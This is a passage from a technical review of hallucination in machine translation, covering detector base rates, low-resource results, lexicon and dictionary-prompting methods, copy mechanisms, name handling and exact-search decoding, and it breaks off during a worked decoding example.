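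The hallucination rate also varied with text length. In what appears to be the full set of translations, it was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, lowest for those between 100 and 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Since 0.24% is about seven times the overall ratio, either very short texts make up a small part of the collection or this figure includes cases that are not among the 5,435.

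Wu and colleagues suggest that short texts give a model too little context and that its attention drifts in long ones. The hallucination rate may rise for long texts simply because they contain more words, which would increase the rate per text even if the rate per word stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues found that leading LLMs hallucinated at rates close to zero on older test sets, including the German–English corpus and HalOmi. Many of the inputs in those sets had caused trouble for much smaller encoder-decoder models. LLMs evidently do not share those weaknesses, but they have others that the older inputs do not expose. HalloMTBench may become outdated in the same way, because its inputs caused trouble for models from 2024 and 2025.

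### What rarity does to a detector

If p is the share of translations that are hallucinations, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, the share of its alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{hallucination}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.05\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1 in 3,000 translations is hallucinated. Three million translations then contain 1,000 hallucinations, and a detector that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also flags 5% of the 2,999,000 other translations, it raises about 149,950 false alarms. Only about 0.6% of its 150,850 alarms are right, so an editor would have to check about 168 flagged translations for every hallucination found. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of the other translations.

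The same detector would be much more useful where hallucinations are common. In low-resource directions, an average of 11% of the largest M2M model's translations are hallucinations. At that rate, about 69% of the detector's alarms would be correct. But most detectors perform worse on low-resource languages, so a real detector's figure would probably be lower.

### Low-resource languages in 2026

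HalloMTBench does not include low-resource languages, and no overall hallucination rate appears to have been published for 2026 translation systems in any language. Large human-labelled collections like HAT could help fill this gap.

The closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who in 2026 tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) on TICO-19 in 36 languages. Three of the LLMs are small, cheap versions, and the researchers switched off reasoning in both GPT-5.4 models, so the results may not reflect the best LLMs can do.

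Four people rated samples of the English output from Gemini and Microsoft by comparing it with reference translations. They counted critical errors, which could be hallucinations, misleading mistranslations, insults or output in the wrong language, so the figures are not hallucination rates. Gemini made critical errors in 38% to 60% of the 42 sentences translated from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, depending on the rater. It made them in about 7% of sentences from Lingala and Eritrean Tigrinya, and in at most 2.4% from Hindi. Microsoft had similar rates for Hindi and Lingala but reached 11% for Tigrinya, and it did not support Dinka.

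The LLMs also differed in how often they gave no translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of 2,100 Dinka sentences into English, usually with a message that it did not know the language well enough. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was given to translate into Kanuri. GPT-5.4 attempted both languages, but its translations from Dinka scored only 5 BLEU, or 9 without the sentences that OpenAI's content filter blocked. GPT-5.4 also turned a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance powers into one about people having ten fingers and ten toes.

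Claude Haiku would look very unreliable on Dinka if failed attempts counted as hallucinations, as they do in the 2023 perturbation test. But a reader who gets a refusal knows there is no translation, while an invented sentence may mislead them. Researchers would have to report refusals separately for a hallucination rate to be useful for such languages.

In 2023, LLMs produced almost no oscillatory hallucinations, in which the output repeats itself, but GPT-4o and Claude Haiku later got stuck repeating syllables when translating into Nigerian Fulfulde.

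Some inventions stay on the topic of the source, which makes them harder to notice. For example, one Dinka sentence meant that the World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls, because COVID-19 is a respiratory disease. Gemini's English translation was that the organization had not yet approved masks for preventing the spread of COVID-19.

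## Adding dictionaries

To keep models from writing the wrong word, such as Norway for Tunisia, researchers have built bilingual dictionaries into the network, mixed them into its training data and, with LLMs, put dictionary entries in the prompt.

### Lexicon probabilities inside the network

Older statistical systems rarely replaced one country with another, because they stored word pairs explicitly and could learn a pair from a single example. Arthur and colleagues gave a neural system a similar memory. An alignment program goes through the training pairs and estimates p_lex(y | x_j), the probability that the source word x_j translates as y. When the decoder is about to write word t, the method averages these probabilities over the source words, using the attention weights a_tj:

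$$p_{\text{lex}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_j a_{tj}\,p_{\text{lex}}(y_t\mid x_j)$$

They tried two ways of combining the result with the network's own prediction. The bias method adds its logarithm to the network's scores s_t before the softmax:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\text{softmax}\big(s_t+\log(p_{\text{lex}}+\epsilon)\big),\qquad \epsilon=0.001$$

The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite for words the lexicon doesn't propose. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average instead:

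$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\lambda\,p_{\text{lex}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}$$

The weight λ starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it.

Suppose the decoder puts 80% of its attention on "Tunisia", and the lexicon gives the Japanese word for Tunisia a probability of 0.9. The averaged probability is 0.72 for Tunisia and 0 for Norway. The bias method then multiplies the odds of Tunisia over Norway by 0.721/0.001, or 721. Odds of ten to one for Norway would become about 72 to one for Tunisia. Interpolation changes the odds less. If the network gave Norway 0.6 and Tunisia 0.06, Tunisia would win by only 0.39 to 0.30.

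The bias method corrected the Tunisia sentence, as well as a question about extramarital affairs that the ordinary system had translated as a question about soccer. The table gives English-to-Japanese BLEU scores for a lexicon learned from the training pairs and for a handmade dictionary with 104,000 entries.

| | Travel phrases | Wikipedia articles about Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| No lexicon | 48.3 | 20.9 |
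| Learned lexicon, bias | 49.7 | 23.2 |
| Learned lexicon, interpolation | 48.0 | 18.2 |
| Handmade dictionary, bias | 49.1 | 20.8 |
| Handmade dictionary, interpolation | 51.0 | 20.9 |

The learned lexicon came from the system's own training pairs, so it added no new information. Its success on the Kyoto articles shows that the network had failed to learn some of the word translations in those pairs. The handmade dictionary contained new information, but it covered only 35% of the distinct English words in the travel data and under 10% of those in the Kyoto data.

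Arthur and colleagues also measured the share of rare words in the reference translations that appeared in the output. With the learned lexicon and the bias method, this share rose from 17% to 50% on the travel phrases but only from 17.7% to 19.3% on the Kyoto articles. The travel test has 508 short sentences, so it can't contain many rare words.

Both methods rely on the decoder's attention. If the decoder attends to the wrong source word, the lexicon supplies a translation of that word. The methods therefore work better on substituted words than on detached hallucinations, but they may prevent some larger failures. In one example, the source sentence was a request to put fragile things in a safe place. The ordinary system used the noun "valuables" and then wrote that the speaker wanted to put them out safely. With the right noun from the lexicon, the system also translated the rest of the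 sentence correctly.

### Why frequent words win

Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for the cause of such substitutions in the network's last layer. Their Uzbek example quotes the American scientist Anthony Fauci, but the translation attributes the quote to "James Chan". Margaret Chan, a former head of the World Health Organization, appeared in the training data more often than Fauci did.

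The last layer scores each candidate word e by comparing its embedding W_e with h, the list of numbers that represents the source and the words already written:

$$\text{score}(e)=\lVert W_e\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_e+b_e$$

The cosine measures how well the word fits the context, and b_e is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word. The bars denote a vector's length. Frequent words generally have longer embeddings, which raises their scores whenever they fit the context at all. In the Fauci sentence, h had a length of 19.5.

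| Candidate | Embedding length | Cosine | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 |

Fauci fits the context better and has the smaller penalty, but Chan scores higher because its embedding is longer. If both embeddings had a length of 5 and nothing else changed, Fauci would score about 13.7 and Chan about 12.5.

Nguyen and Chiang therefore fixed the length of every output embedding, and of h, at a constant. They also added a small lexical module, which averages the source words' embeddings, weighted by attention, and passes the result through a small network to produce a second score for every candidate word. Because the module uses the source words' embeddings and not the surrounding context, it is less likely to favor a word that merely sounds natural. It trains with the rest of the system and needs no separate lexicon.

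With fixed lengths alone, the system replaced the scientist's name with two unknown-word symbols. When the module was added, the system output "Anthony Fauci". The main network still gave Chan a slightly higher fit score than Fauci (0.546 against 0.522), but the module's cosine was 0.762 for Fauci and 0.150 for Chan.

Fixing the lengths raised BLEU from 12.6 to 16.4 for Turkish-to-English translation, and adding the module raised it to 19.1. Nguyen and Chiang's version of Arthur and colleagues' method reached 16.3. The two changes also helped when the systems split words into pieces, adding 1.2 to 4.3 points in seven language pairs with little training data. On a much larger English–German collection, fixed lengths alone added 2.5 points, but adding the module cut the gain to 0.7. A direct link from a source word to its translation seems to help most when the network has had few chances to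 learn that translation. The systems were recurrent networks from before the Transformer became standard, and neither study counted hallucinations.

### Dictionaries as training data

Many languages have no translated sentences from which to learn a lexicon, but people can write one. *GATITOS* (Jones, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), the published version of *BILEX RX*, tested such lexicons on a model with 475 million parameters that covers about 200 languages. The paper's own lexicon, also called GATITOS, contains some 4,000 English entries translated by people. About 93% of the entries are single words, including numbers, months and the most common English words. The lexicon covered 24 languages during the experiments and later grew to 170. The researchers also used part of PanLex, a database compiled from some 2,500 dictionaries, which provided 66 million word pairs of uneven quality.

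They tried three ways of turning a lexicon into training examples. In the table, Spanish stands in for a low-resource language.

| Method | Input | Output the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | lion | león |
| Swapped words | The león is stronger than the tigre. | The lion is stronger than the tiger. |
| Hints in front | lion león tiger tigre The lion is [hidden words] | stronger than the tiger |

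In the swapping method, a program replaces each word in the lexicon with its translation 40% of the time, and the model has to restore the original sentence. This puts "león" among the English words that usually surround "lion", which pushes the model to treat the two as equivalent. Swapping and hints also work with translated sentences, where the model receives the altered source sentence and has to produce the normal translation.

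The next table covers languages that had a GATITOS lexicon but no translated sentences in the training data. It gives the change in chrF compared with a model trained without a lexicon.

| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a lexicon | 26.6 | 36.1 |
| Word pairs | +5.1 | +2.4 |
| Swapped words in ordinary text | +4.8 | +1.5 |
| Hints in ordinary text | +5.6 | +2.0 |
| Swapped words in ordinary text, plus word pairs | +7.0 | +2.9 |
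| Swapped words in translated text | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Hints in translated text | +3.0 | +1.2 |

The simplest method, adding the word pairs as if they were very short sentences, produced most of the best method's improvement. Altering the translated sentences lowered the average score across all languages by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from GATITOS, the small handmade lexicon. Adding word pairs raised scores for translation from English by 5.1 points in languages where GATITOS was available, but by only 1.4 points on average across all the languages without translated sentences, where most entries came only from PanLex. In larger models, Jones and colleagues found that GATITOS improved chrF about five times as much as the bigger, noisier lexicon. Wrong entries teach a model wrong words, which does more harm if the model has already learned most of the right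 ones.

The gains were also smaller in a larger model with more training text, where word pairs added 2.2 points and word pairs combined with swapping added 3.4. Larger models probably learn more word translations without a lexicon, so adding one helps them less.

A model trained with hints could in principle also receive them when translating new text, so a user could add a word without retraining the model. Jones and colleagues tried this, and it did not improve the translations.

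Translated sentences also helped far more than word lists. In a direct comparison, they added about 10 points and the lexicon added about 3.5. A sentence shows how a word changes form and which words go with it, while a lexicon gives only one form in isolation. *SMOL* (2025), which presents a collection of professional translations, reports similar results for a more recent LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash. In eight languages, including Kikuyu, Bodo and South Ndebele, further training on translated sentences and documents raised the model's score by about 9 points on average. Adding GATITOS to the training data raised it by another half point.

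### Dictionary entries in the prompt

An LLM can be given dictionary entries in its prompt without further training. Ghazvininejad, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Dictionary-based Phrase-level Prompting of Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, tested this on two models from 2022, OPT and Bloom, each with about 175 billion parameters. The prompt gives the source sentence, then up to three translations for each word in the sentence that appears in the dictionary, except the 500 most common words. Four worked examples show the model what to do.

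One Indonesian sentence says that the only insects unable to fold back their wings are dragonflies and mayflies. Without dictionary hints, the model translated it as "At present, the only bird that cannot fly is the capuchin monkey." With hints for "insects", "fold", "dragonfly" and "fly", its only error was translating "mayflies" as "damselflies". The dictionary had entries for the two halves of the Indonesian word for mayfly but not for the whole word.

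The average gain was much smaller than this example suggests, at 0.9 BLEU for OPT and 1.1 for Bloom across ten languages in both directions. These languages, which included Danish, Italian and Indonesian, were not especially short of text. In German–English tests on medical, legal, software and Koran texts, the gain was 9.4 points, but the researchers had extracted the dictionary from translations of the same kind of text, so the hints also gave the model wording typical of the domain.

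Coverage limited the benefit. The dictionaries contained roughly a third of the distinct words in the source texts. When the researchers removed entries at random, the hints stopped helping Indonesian-to-English translation once coverage fell below about 20%.

Extra translations for a word can also do harm. Without hints, the model perfectly translated a sentence about animals reaching islands by swimming, flying or floating. When the hints for the word meaning "animals" included "beast" and "beasts", it wrote that they came "by beaching, flying, or swimming". When Ghazvininejad and colleagues gave only the translation that appeared in the reference, OPT gained another 1.1 points on average. A real user has no reference to choose from, so this is the gain that perfect choices would bring.

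### Counting the confused words

Better word endings or word order can also raise chrF and BLEU, so a higher score doesn't show how many invented words a dictionary removed. In *Alligators All Around*, Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues (2025) counted the errors directly. They tested a smaller model distilled from the thousand-language system of Bapna and colleagues, which had confused lions with hyenas and snakes.

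They listed animals, colours, weekdays, months and numbers, and found every occurrence of these words in the English reference translations. If the reference has "lion" and the output does too, the word counts as correct. If the output has "alligator" instead, it counts as a confusion. If the output has no word from the same category, it counts as neither.

An LLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then edited the translations with the language's entire GATITOS lexicon in its prompt. In an example from Udmurt, a language of Russia, the translation model wrote "Monday through Friday", and the LLM corrected it to "Monday through Saturday". Across 122 languages, the rate of confusions in translations into English fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The table shows the results for the 20% of languages with the most confusions.

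| | Correct | Confused | Neither | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 49.6% | 8.3% | 42.2% | 45.3 |
| Edited without a lexicon | 51.1% | 7.2% | 41.7% | 44.9 |
| Edited with matching entries only | 53.0% | 6.0% | 40.9% | 43.7 |
| Edited with the whole lexicon | 57.0% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 46.3 |

Using the whole lexicon removed about two fifths of the confusions. Some of that reduction came from the editing itself, since the LLM removed about one in eight without any lexicon. chrF can be misleading here, because in the third row the model confused fewer words than before but its chrF score dropped by 1.6 points.

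This is the most direct evidence that dictionaries reduce substituted words, but the test favours them because every word on the list is in GATITOS, which lacks many of the rare words that cause trouble in practice. The "neither" column is also large, and it combines harmless synonyms, such as "a dozen" for "twelve", with omissions and possibly whole sentences detached from the source. Nielsen and colleagues did not separate these, so their results don't show whether a dictionary prevents detached hallucinations.

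### Finding the right entry

The row for matching entries shows how hard simple lookup is, because a program that searches for the exact source word fails when the word has an ending that the dictionary form lacks. For example, the Udmurt word for April is "oshtolez'" in the lexicon, but "in April 2020" contains "oshtoleze". When the LLM had the whole lexicon in its prompt, the dictionary form appeared in the source for only 56% of the words it recovered. In many of the other cases, the LLM apparently recognised an inflected form or a synonym by itself.

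Developers can instead trace each word to its dictionary form before looking it up. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) does this for Romansh, a language of Switzerland. Its sample prompt links the verb form "stos" to the entry "stuer" and gives the German "müssen" ("must"), with a note that the form is second person singular. The method requires a machine-readable description of the language's grammar, which many low-resource languages lack.

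The same prompt lists four German translations for "violenza": "Heftigkeit" (vehemence), "Gewalt" (violence), "Stärke" (strength) and "Wucht" (force). The LLM has to choose among them. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) explicitly instructs the LLM to choose the meaning that best fits the context and agrees with a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Its prompt also includes a warning that some words have no dictionary entry.

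If there isn't room for every entry, the choice of words matters too. *SLoW* (2025) prioritizes rare words, using public estimates of word frequency. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) reports that this produced better translations than other ways of choosing the same number of entries. This approach is reasonable because an entry for a word the model already knows adds little and can still mislead it.

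Adding more example translations to the prompt may help more than adding a dictionary. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation from English into Efik and Anaang, two languages of Nigeria. The prompt contained 25 example translations similar to the source sentence. Adding a dictionary changed GPT-4.1's scores by +0.55 and +0.05 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by −0.41 and −0.19. Using 50 examples and no dictionary was better in all four cases.

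The study attributes the poor results to the quality of such dictionaries, which are often small, incomplete and full of scanning errors, and does not rule out that better ones would help when examples are scarce. But Wu, Court and Elsner cite a similar result for LLMs given a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of Indonesia. Most of the improvement came from the book's translated examples, and results for Nepali and Guarani were similar.

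### When the entry is wrong

A dictionary can also cause mistranslations if its definitions are wrong. Wu, Court and Elsner gave nine LLMs deliberately wrong definitions of 150 common Mandarin nouns, for instance that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked them to translate sentences containing these nouns into English. The models used the wrong meaning in 75% of their answers. The rate was 64% when the sentence supported the noun's normal meaning and 86% when it supported the wrong one, for example by mentioning ripeness when the noun was defined as "apple".

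The models accepted false definitions more often for rare words (79%), where users most need a dictionary, than for frequent ones (71%). Larger models also followed false definitions more often than smaller ones from the same family. In a second experiment, the false meaning came from the same category as the true one, such as another animal, so the sentence gave no clue that the definition was wrong. The models used the false meaning 80% of the time, so the dictionary itself caused the usual kind of word substitution.

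Ghazvininejad and colleagues found the opposite in 2023. When they shuffled their dictionary so that every hint was wrong, OPT used the false hints less than 1% of the time. Newer models are trained much more to follow instructions, which could explain the change. The older prompts also contained four worked examples. If the hints in those examples came from the shuffled dictionary too, the correct translations beside them would have shown the model that the hints were useless.

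Telling a model to ignore a false definition does not reliably stop it from using that definition. With that instruction in the prompt, the nine models still used the false meaning in 60% of their answers, and seven of them used it more than half the time. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the prompt helped more, reducing use of the false meaning from 75% to 57% overall, and from 64% to 39% in sentences that supported the normal meaning. Presenting dictionary entries as possibilities therefore gives the context more influence, but it would presumably also make a model less likely to adopt a correct entry for a word it has never learned.

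Reasoning before answering had opposite effects in different models. When told to ignore the definition, GPT-5.5 used the false meaning in 29% of its answers without reasoning and in none with reasoning. But reasoning made two Qwen3 models use the false meaning almost every time, even when the prompt told them to ignore the definition. Wu, Court and Elsner recommend leaving unsuitable entries out of the prompt. That is easy when an entry is known to be wrong, but for a low-resource language there may be nobody checking the dictionary who can recognize a wrong entry.

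## Copying words from the source

No dictionary lists every surname, but a system translating between languages that share an alphabet can usually copy the name. Knowles and Koehn (2018), in *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for words that occurred equally often on both sides of English–German sentence pairs. These words made up 1.8% to 9.2% of the text, depending on the collection. Most were names of people, places and organisations, followed in frequency by numbers and other nouns.

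A word's type doesn't determine whether a system should copy it. A system should copy "42" but translate "seven". The abbreviation "GDP" becomes "BIP" in German, an unseen compound like "hallmate" needs translating, and a misspelling like "manfacturer" needs correcting. Even a name can change its ending, as when "Bremen" becomes "Bremer" in "Bremer Magazin".

### Replacing the unknown symbol

Early systems wrote the symbol UNK for any word outside their fixed list. To replace it, a program has to know which source word it stands for. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) trained a network to supply this information in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*. They ran an alignment program on 12 million English–French sentence pairs, then replaced each unknown French word with a symbol that also gave the relative position of its English partner, up to seven places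 away. If both words in "portique écotaxe" ("ecotax portico") were unknown, the symbol for "portique" would point one place to the right and the symbol for "écotaxe" one place to the left.

After translation, a program looks up each of these source words in a dictionary and copies any word it can't find. The dictionary, built from the same alignments, includes only word pairs that the aligner matched more than 100 times, so the program would normally copy a rare name.

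On 3,003 news sentences, the replacements raised the BLEU score of eight combined networks from 34.1 to 36.9. The gain fell to 1.9 points with more training data and a list of 80,000 French words instead of 40,000. The gain was 4.8 points on the 500 sentences with the rarest words. Knowing the positions mattered, because matching unknown symbols to unknown source words in order gained only 0.8 points in a smaller test.

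Pointing to the wrong source word can produce a false statement. In one source sentence, Renamo, a party in Mozambique, "was abandoning the 1992 peace accord". The network pointed to "was" instead of "abandoning", so the finished French sentence meant that Renamo was the peace accord. Before the replacement, the sentence had a gap that would have shown readers a word was missing.

### Pointer and copy networks

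Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Pointing the Unknown Words*, made copying part of the network's prediction. At each step, a small switching network estimates g, the probability that the next word should come from the word list. The attention weight a_j on each source word x_j then serves as the probability of pointing to that word:

$$P(\text{write } w)=g\,P_{\text{list}}(w),\qquad P(\text{copy } x_j)=(1-g)\,a_j$$

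The decoder chooses the most probable option. Suppose it is translating "Frau Mirzayeva" from German and has written "Ms". In the vocabulary list, "Miller" has a probability of 0.3 and UNK has 0.4, and 90% of the attention is on "Mirzayeva".

| Option | g = 0.2 | g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Miller" | 0.06 | 0.285 |
| Write UNK | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Copy "Mirzayeva" | 0.72 | 0.045 |

The system copies the surname when g is 0.2 but outputs UNK when g is 0.95, even though its attention is on the right word. Without an UNK symbol, it would output "Ms Miller" instead.

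CopyNet, which Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) presented in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, has no separate switch. It adds the two ways of producing the same word:

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(y)}+\sum_{j:\,x_j=y}e^{\psi_c(x_j)}\Big)$$

Here ψ_g is the score for generating a word, ψ_c is the score for copying it, and Z is the total over all the options. If generating "Merkel" contributes 2, copying it 5 and everything else 3, the probability of "Merkel" is 7/10. A surname outside the word list gets only the copying term.

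Gulcehre and colleagues' method raised BLEU from 20.19 to 23.76 for English-to-French translation. Besides copying source words, the system could look up their translations in a dictionary, so copying doesn't account for the whole gain. The researchers did not compare their method with Luong and colleagues' simpler replacement step.

A network with ordinary attention can find the right part of the source without reproducing it exactly. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests on artificial strings, the network had to reproduce a random run of up to 15 symbols inside a fixed pattern. CopyNet got the whole string right 93.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a network with ordinary attention. With two runs, the figures were 77.5% and 2.6%. Gu and colleagues also tested CopyNet on summaries and dialogue, but not on translation.

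### Training on copied sentences

Currey, Miceli Barone and Heafield (2017), in *Copied Monolingual Data Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, changed the training data rather than the network. They took sentences in the target language, used each one as both source and translation, and mixed these pairs with real translation pairs. The systems they compared also trained on back-translations of the same sentences.

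To measure copying directly, they counted how many of the words shared by the source and the reference translation also appeared in the output. Each cell in the table gives the result first without the copied sentences and then with them.

| Direction | BLEU (2016 test) | Words correctly copied |
|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish | 12.8 → 14.0 | 77.3% → 82.0% |
| Turkish to English | 18.5 → 18.9 | 85.0% → 89.1% |
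| English to Romanian | 23.8 → 24.5 | 71.5% → 78.5% |
| Romanian to English | 34.5 → 35.7 | 85.3% → 91.5% |
| English to German | 33.3 → 33.3 | 78.5% → 78.6% |
| German to English | 40.1 → 40.2 | 91.4% → 91.1% |

Adding the copied sentences eliminated some word substitutions. Without them, the system changed the Peterson Institute to the Carson Institute and the football coach Phillip Cocu to Phillip Coker. Using the back-translations twice helped less than adding the copies, so the gain did not come just from repeating good sentences. The German systems had 5.9 million real sentence pairs, compared with about 207,000 for Turkish, and had probably learned from those when to copy.

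### Copying without a special mechanism

A system that splits words into pieces can spell out almost any name, so explicit copy mechanisms became mostly unnecessary in translation. Araabi and colleagues describe splitting words as the mainstream approach.

To study what makes neural translation systems copy a word, Knowles and Koehn put different words into sentence templates such as "Therefore, Mrs [name], your role in this is invaluable." The English–German system copied the unseen name "Lutreo". It also wrote "Frau June", although "June" was copied in only 0.8% of its occurrences in the training data. The surrounding words can therefore override what the system has learned about a particular word.

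Capitalization also affects copying. The system copied unseen names 82% of the time with their normal capitalization, 40% in lower case and 94% in capitals. Words in capitals are also split into more pieces, and words with more pieces were copied more often, but capitalization still made a difference among words with the same number of pieces.

Knowles and Koehn also examined 186 cases in which the system failed to copy an unseen name that it should have copied. It altered the name in 102 of them, often only slightly, as in "Bischnu" for "Bishnu", and dropped it in 24. About three quarters of the other 60 were substitutions. The system also substituted names it had seen in training, and in one case it replaced the German city of Halle with Dublin.

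Newer encoder-decoder models can copy reliably. *Towards English* (2026) tested a version of NLLB further trained on English–Mizo legal texts (Mizo is a language of north-eastern India). Of 842 names and similar items that appear unchanged in the reference translations, the model reproduced 814, altered 15 and omitted 13. One alteration turned "District Councils" into "District Council", which could change which body a ruling refers to.

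### Copying too much

A system that learns to copy may also copy words it should translate. An untranslated sentence contains no invented words, but a reader who doesn't know the source language can't understand it.

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Auli and colleagues found that the translation was largely a copy of the source in between 1.1% and 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard training collections. Their English–French system copied 2.6% of its test sentences with greedy decoding and 3.5% with a beam of 20. When they replaced 1% of the translations in a clean English–German collection with copies of the source, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. When they replaced 10%, BLEU fell by more than half for every beam size except 1.

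The system gave the first word of a copy a very low probability, but after about three words it was almost certain to continue copying. Suppose the first of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.01 and the others 0.99. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.008. A good translation of the same length might have a probability of only 0.75 for each token, because many other wordings are possible, and its total probability would be about 0.003. Greedy decoding rejects the copy at the first token, while a wide beam may keep it. Wang and Sennrich later found the same effect with output sentences unrelated to the source.

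Ott and colleagues reduced copying by filtering the training data and by discarding finished translations that overlapped too much with the source. The two steps together raised the best BLEU score by 0.5 points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Currey and colleagues, who added hundreds of thousands of copies without harm. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) showed in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* that the effect depends on the language of the copies. They added copied sentences equal to 5% of the training data for a German–English system. Copied German sentences cut BLEU from 27.2 to 17.6, while copied English sentences left it unchanged. With 20% copied German, 60% of the outputs were exact copies of the source.

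Training a German-to-English system on German sentences paired with copies of themselves teaches it to output German for German input, which directly conflicts with translation. Copied English sentences teach it to leave English unchanged, which is harmless because the input in actual use contains little English apart from names and similar words. Currey and colleagues copied only sentences in the target language.

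Pre-training can also cause too much copying. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, studied mBART, a network that first learns to restore damaged text and then to translate. Restoring text means copying about 65% of the tokens, compared with under 10% in translation. After English–German training, 10.8% of the words in mBART's output were copies, compared with 9.3% for a system without pre-training and 8.5% in the reference translations. With pre-training, the share of copied words that did not appear in the reference rose from 17.4% to 27.6% overall and from 14.5% to 27.3% for names. In one case, mBART translated the rank "Field Marshal" as "Feldherr Marshal", leaving "Marshal" in English.

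One remedy multiplies the probability of every source word by a constant, usually 0.7. If the source word "Marshal" has a probability of 0.5 and its translation "Marschall" has 0.4, the penalty lowers "Marshal" to 0.35 and the model chooses "Marschall". It would still copy a source word with a probability of 0.9. The penalty cut the share of wrong copies from 27.6% to 16.8%, although BLEU rose only from 29.4 to 29.6. On software texts, which contain many terms that should be copied, the best constant was 1.2, which raises the probability of copying.

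LLMs still sometimes copy words they should translate. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested them on artificial languages. In most of its errors, GPT-5 chose the wrong word from the target language, left a source word unchanged, or omitted words.

### Names that need more than copying

Copying doesn't work when the two languages use different scripts. The system has to write the name in new letters, and spelling rules often give the wrong result. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested five automatic schemes on names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, and they produced the usual Latin spelling for only 0.8% to 4.5% of the names. About four fifths of the names were of foreign origin, so the Devanagari spelling was already an approximation of the sound. *ParsTranslit* (2025) converted text between Tajik, which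 uses Cyrillic letters, and Farsi, which uses Arabic ones, and found that names were the hardest category for every model.

Respelling a name can also produce an invented one. *MultimodalHugs* (2025) compared two systems for translating Hebrew into English. One turned the Turkish city of Gaziantep into "Gittagnet". The other got Gaziantep right but turned Dalhousie University into the "University of Delauzzi in Leipzig", adding a city that is not in the source.

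Other names have established translations that no spelling rule could produce. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, literally "The Young Holden". In *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Conia, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test of more than 50,000 translations of short English questions into ten languages. The questions contain names that differ greatly between languages. They score each name separately, accepting any valid alternative, because ordinary quality scores can miss a wrong name.

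*VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, by Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas, describes an English–Spanish system that scored 87.09 on COMET, which suggests good translations, but got only 24.62% of the names right, even though the researchers had added about 240,000 pairs of names to its data. It came last of 34 systems, so it is an extreme case.

Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* that an LLM given the right name may still not use it. They added a step in which the LLM checks the names in its own translation.

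Changing the names in a sentence can also make it harder for some models to translate. In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the people, places and organisations in test sentences with local ones, for example Nigerian ones in Yoruba sentences, and had 32 open-weight models translate both versions into English. Scores fell by only about half a BLEU point on average, but two models lost more than 8 points. Models built specially for translation tended to lose more than general LLMs. Most models missed 10% to 30% of the words that appeared only in the new reference translations, although some of these misses were probably valid alternatives.

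## Changing how the next word is chosen

Developers can change the decoding rule, which turns a model's probabilities into a sentence, without retraining the model. This can prevent some hallucinations because the most probable translation is not always a good one.

### The most probable translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search program that always finds a model's most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the program abandons any partial translation that is already less probable than a complete one it has found. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English–German Transformer.

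| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search gave good results partly because it failed to find these empty translations.

The most probable output can be empty, in which case it contains no invented words, but it can also be a sentence unrelated to the source. Like an untranslated copy of the source, such a sentence may have only one likely wording, while the probability of a correct translation is split among many.

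Suppose the German source means "the train is late", and a model that has seen too many hotel reviews can write only four translations:

| Translation | Probability of each word | Total |
|---|---|---|
| the train is late | 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.252 |
| the train is delayed | 0.7 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.168 |
| the train runs late | 0.7 × 1 × 0.4 × 1 | 0.280 |
| breakfast was very good | 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.300 |

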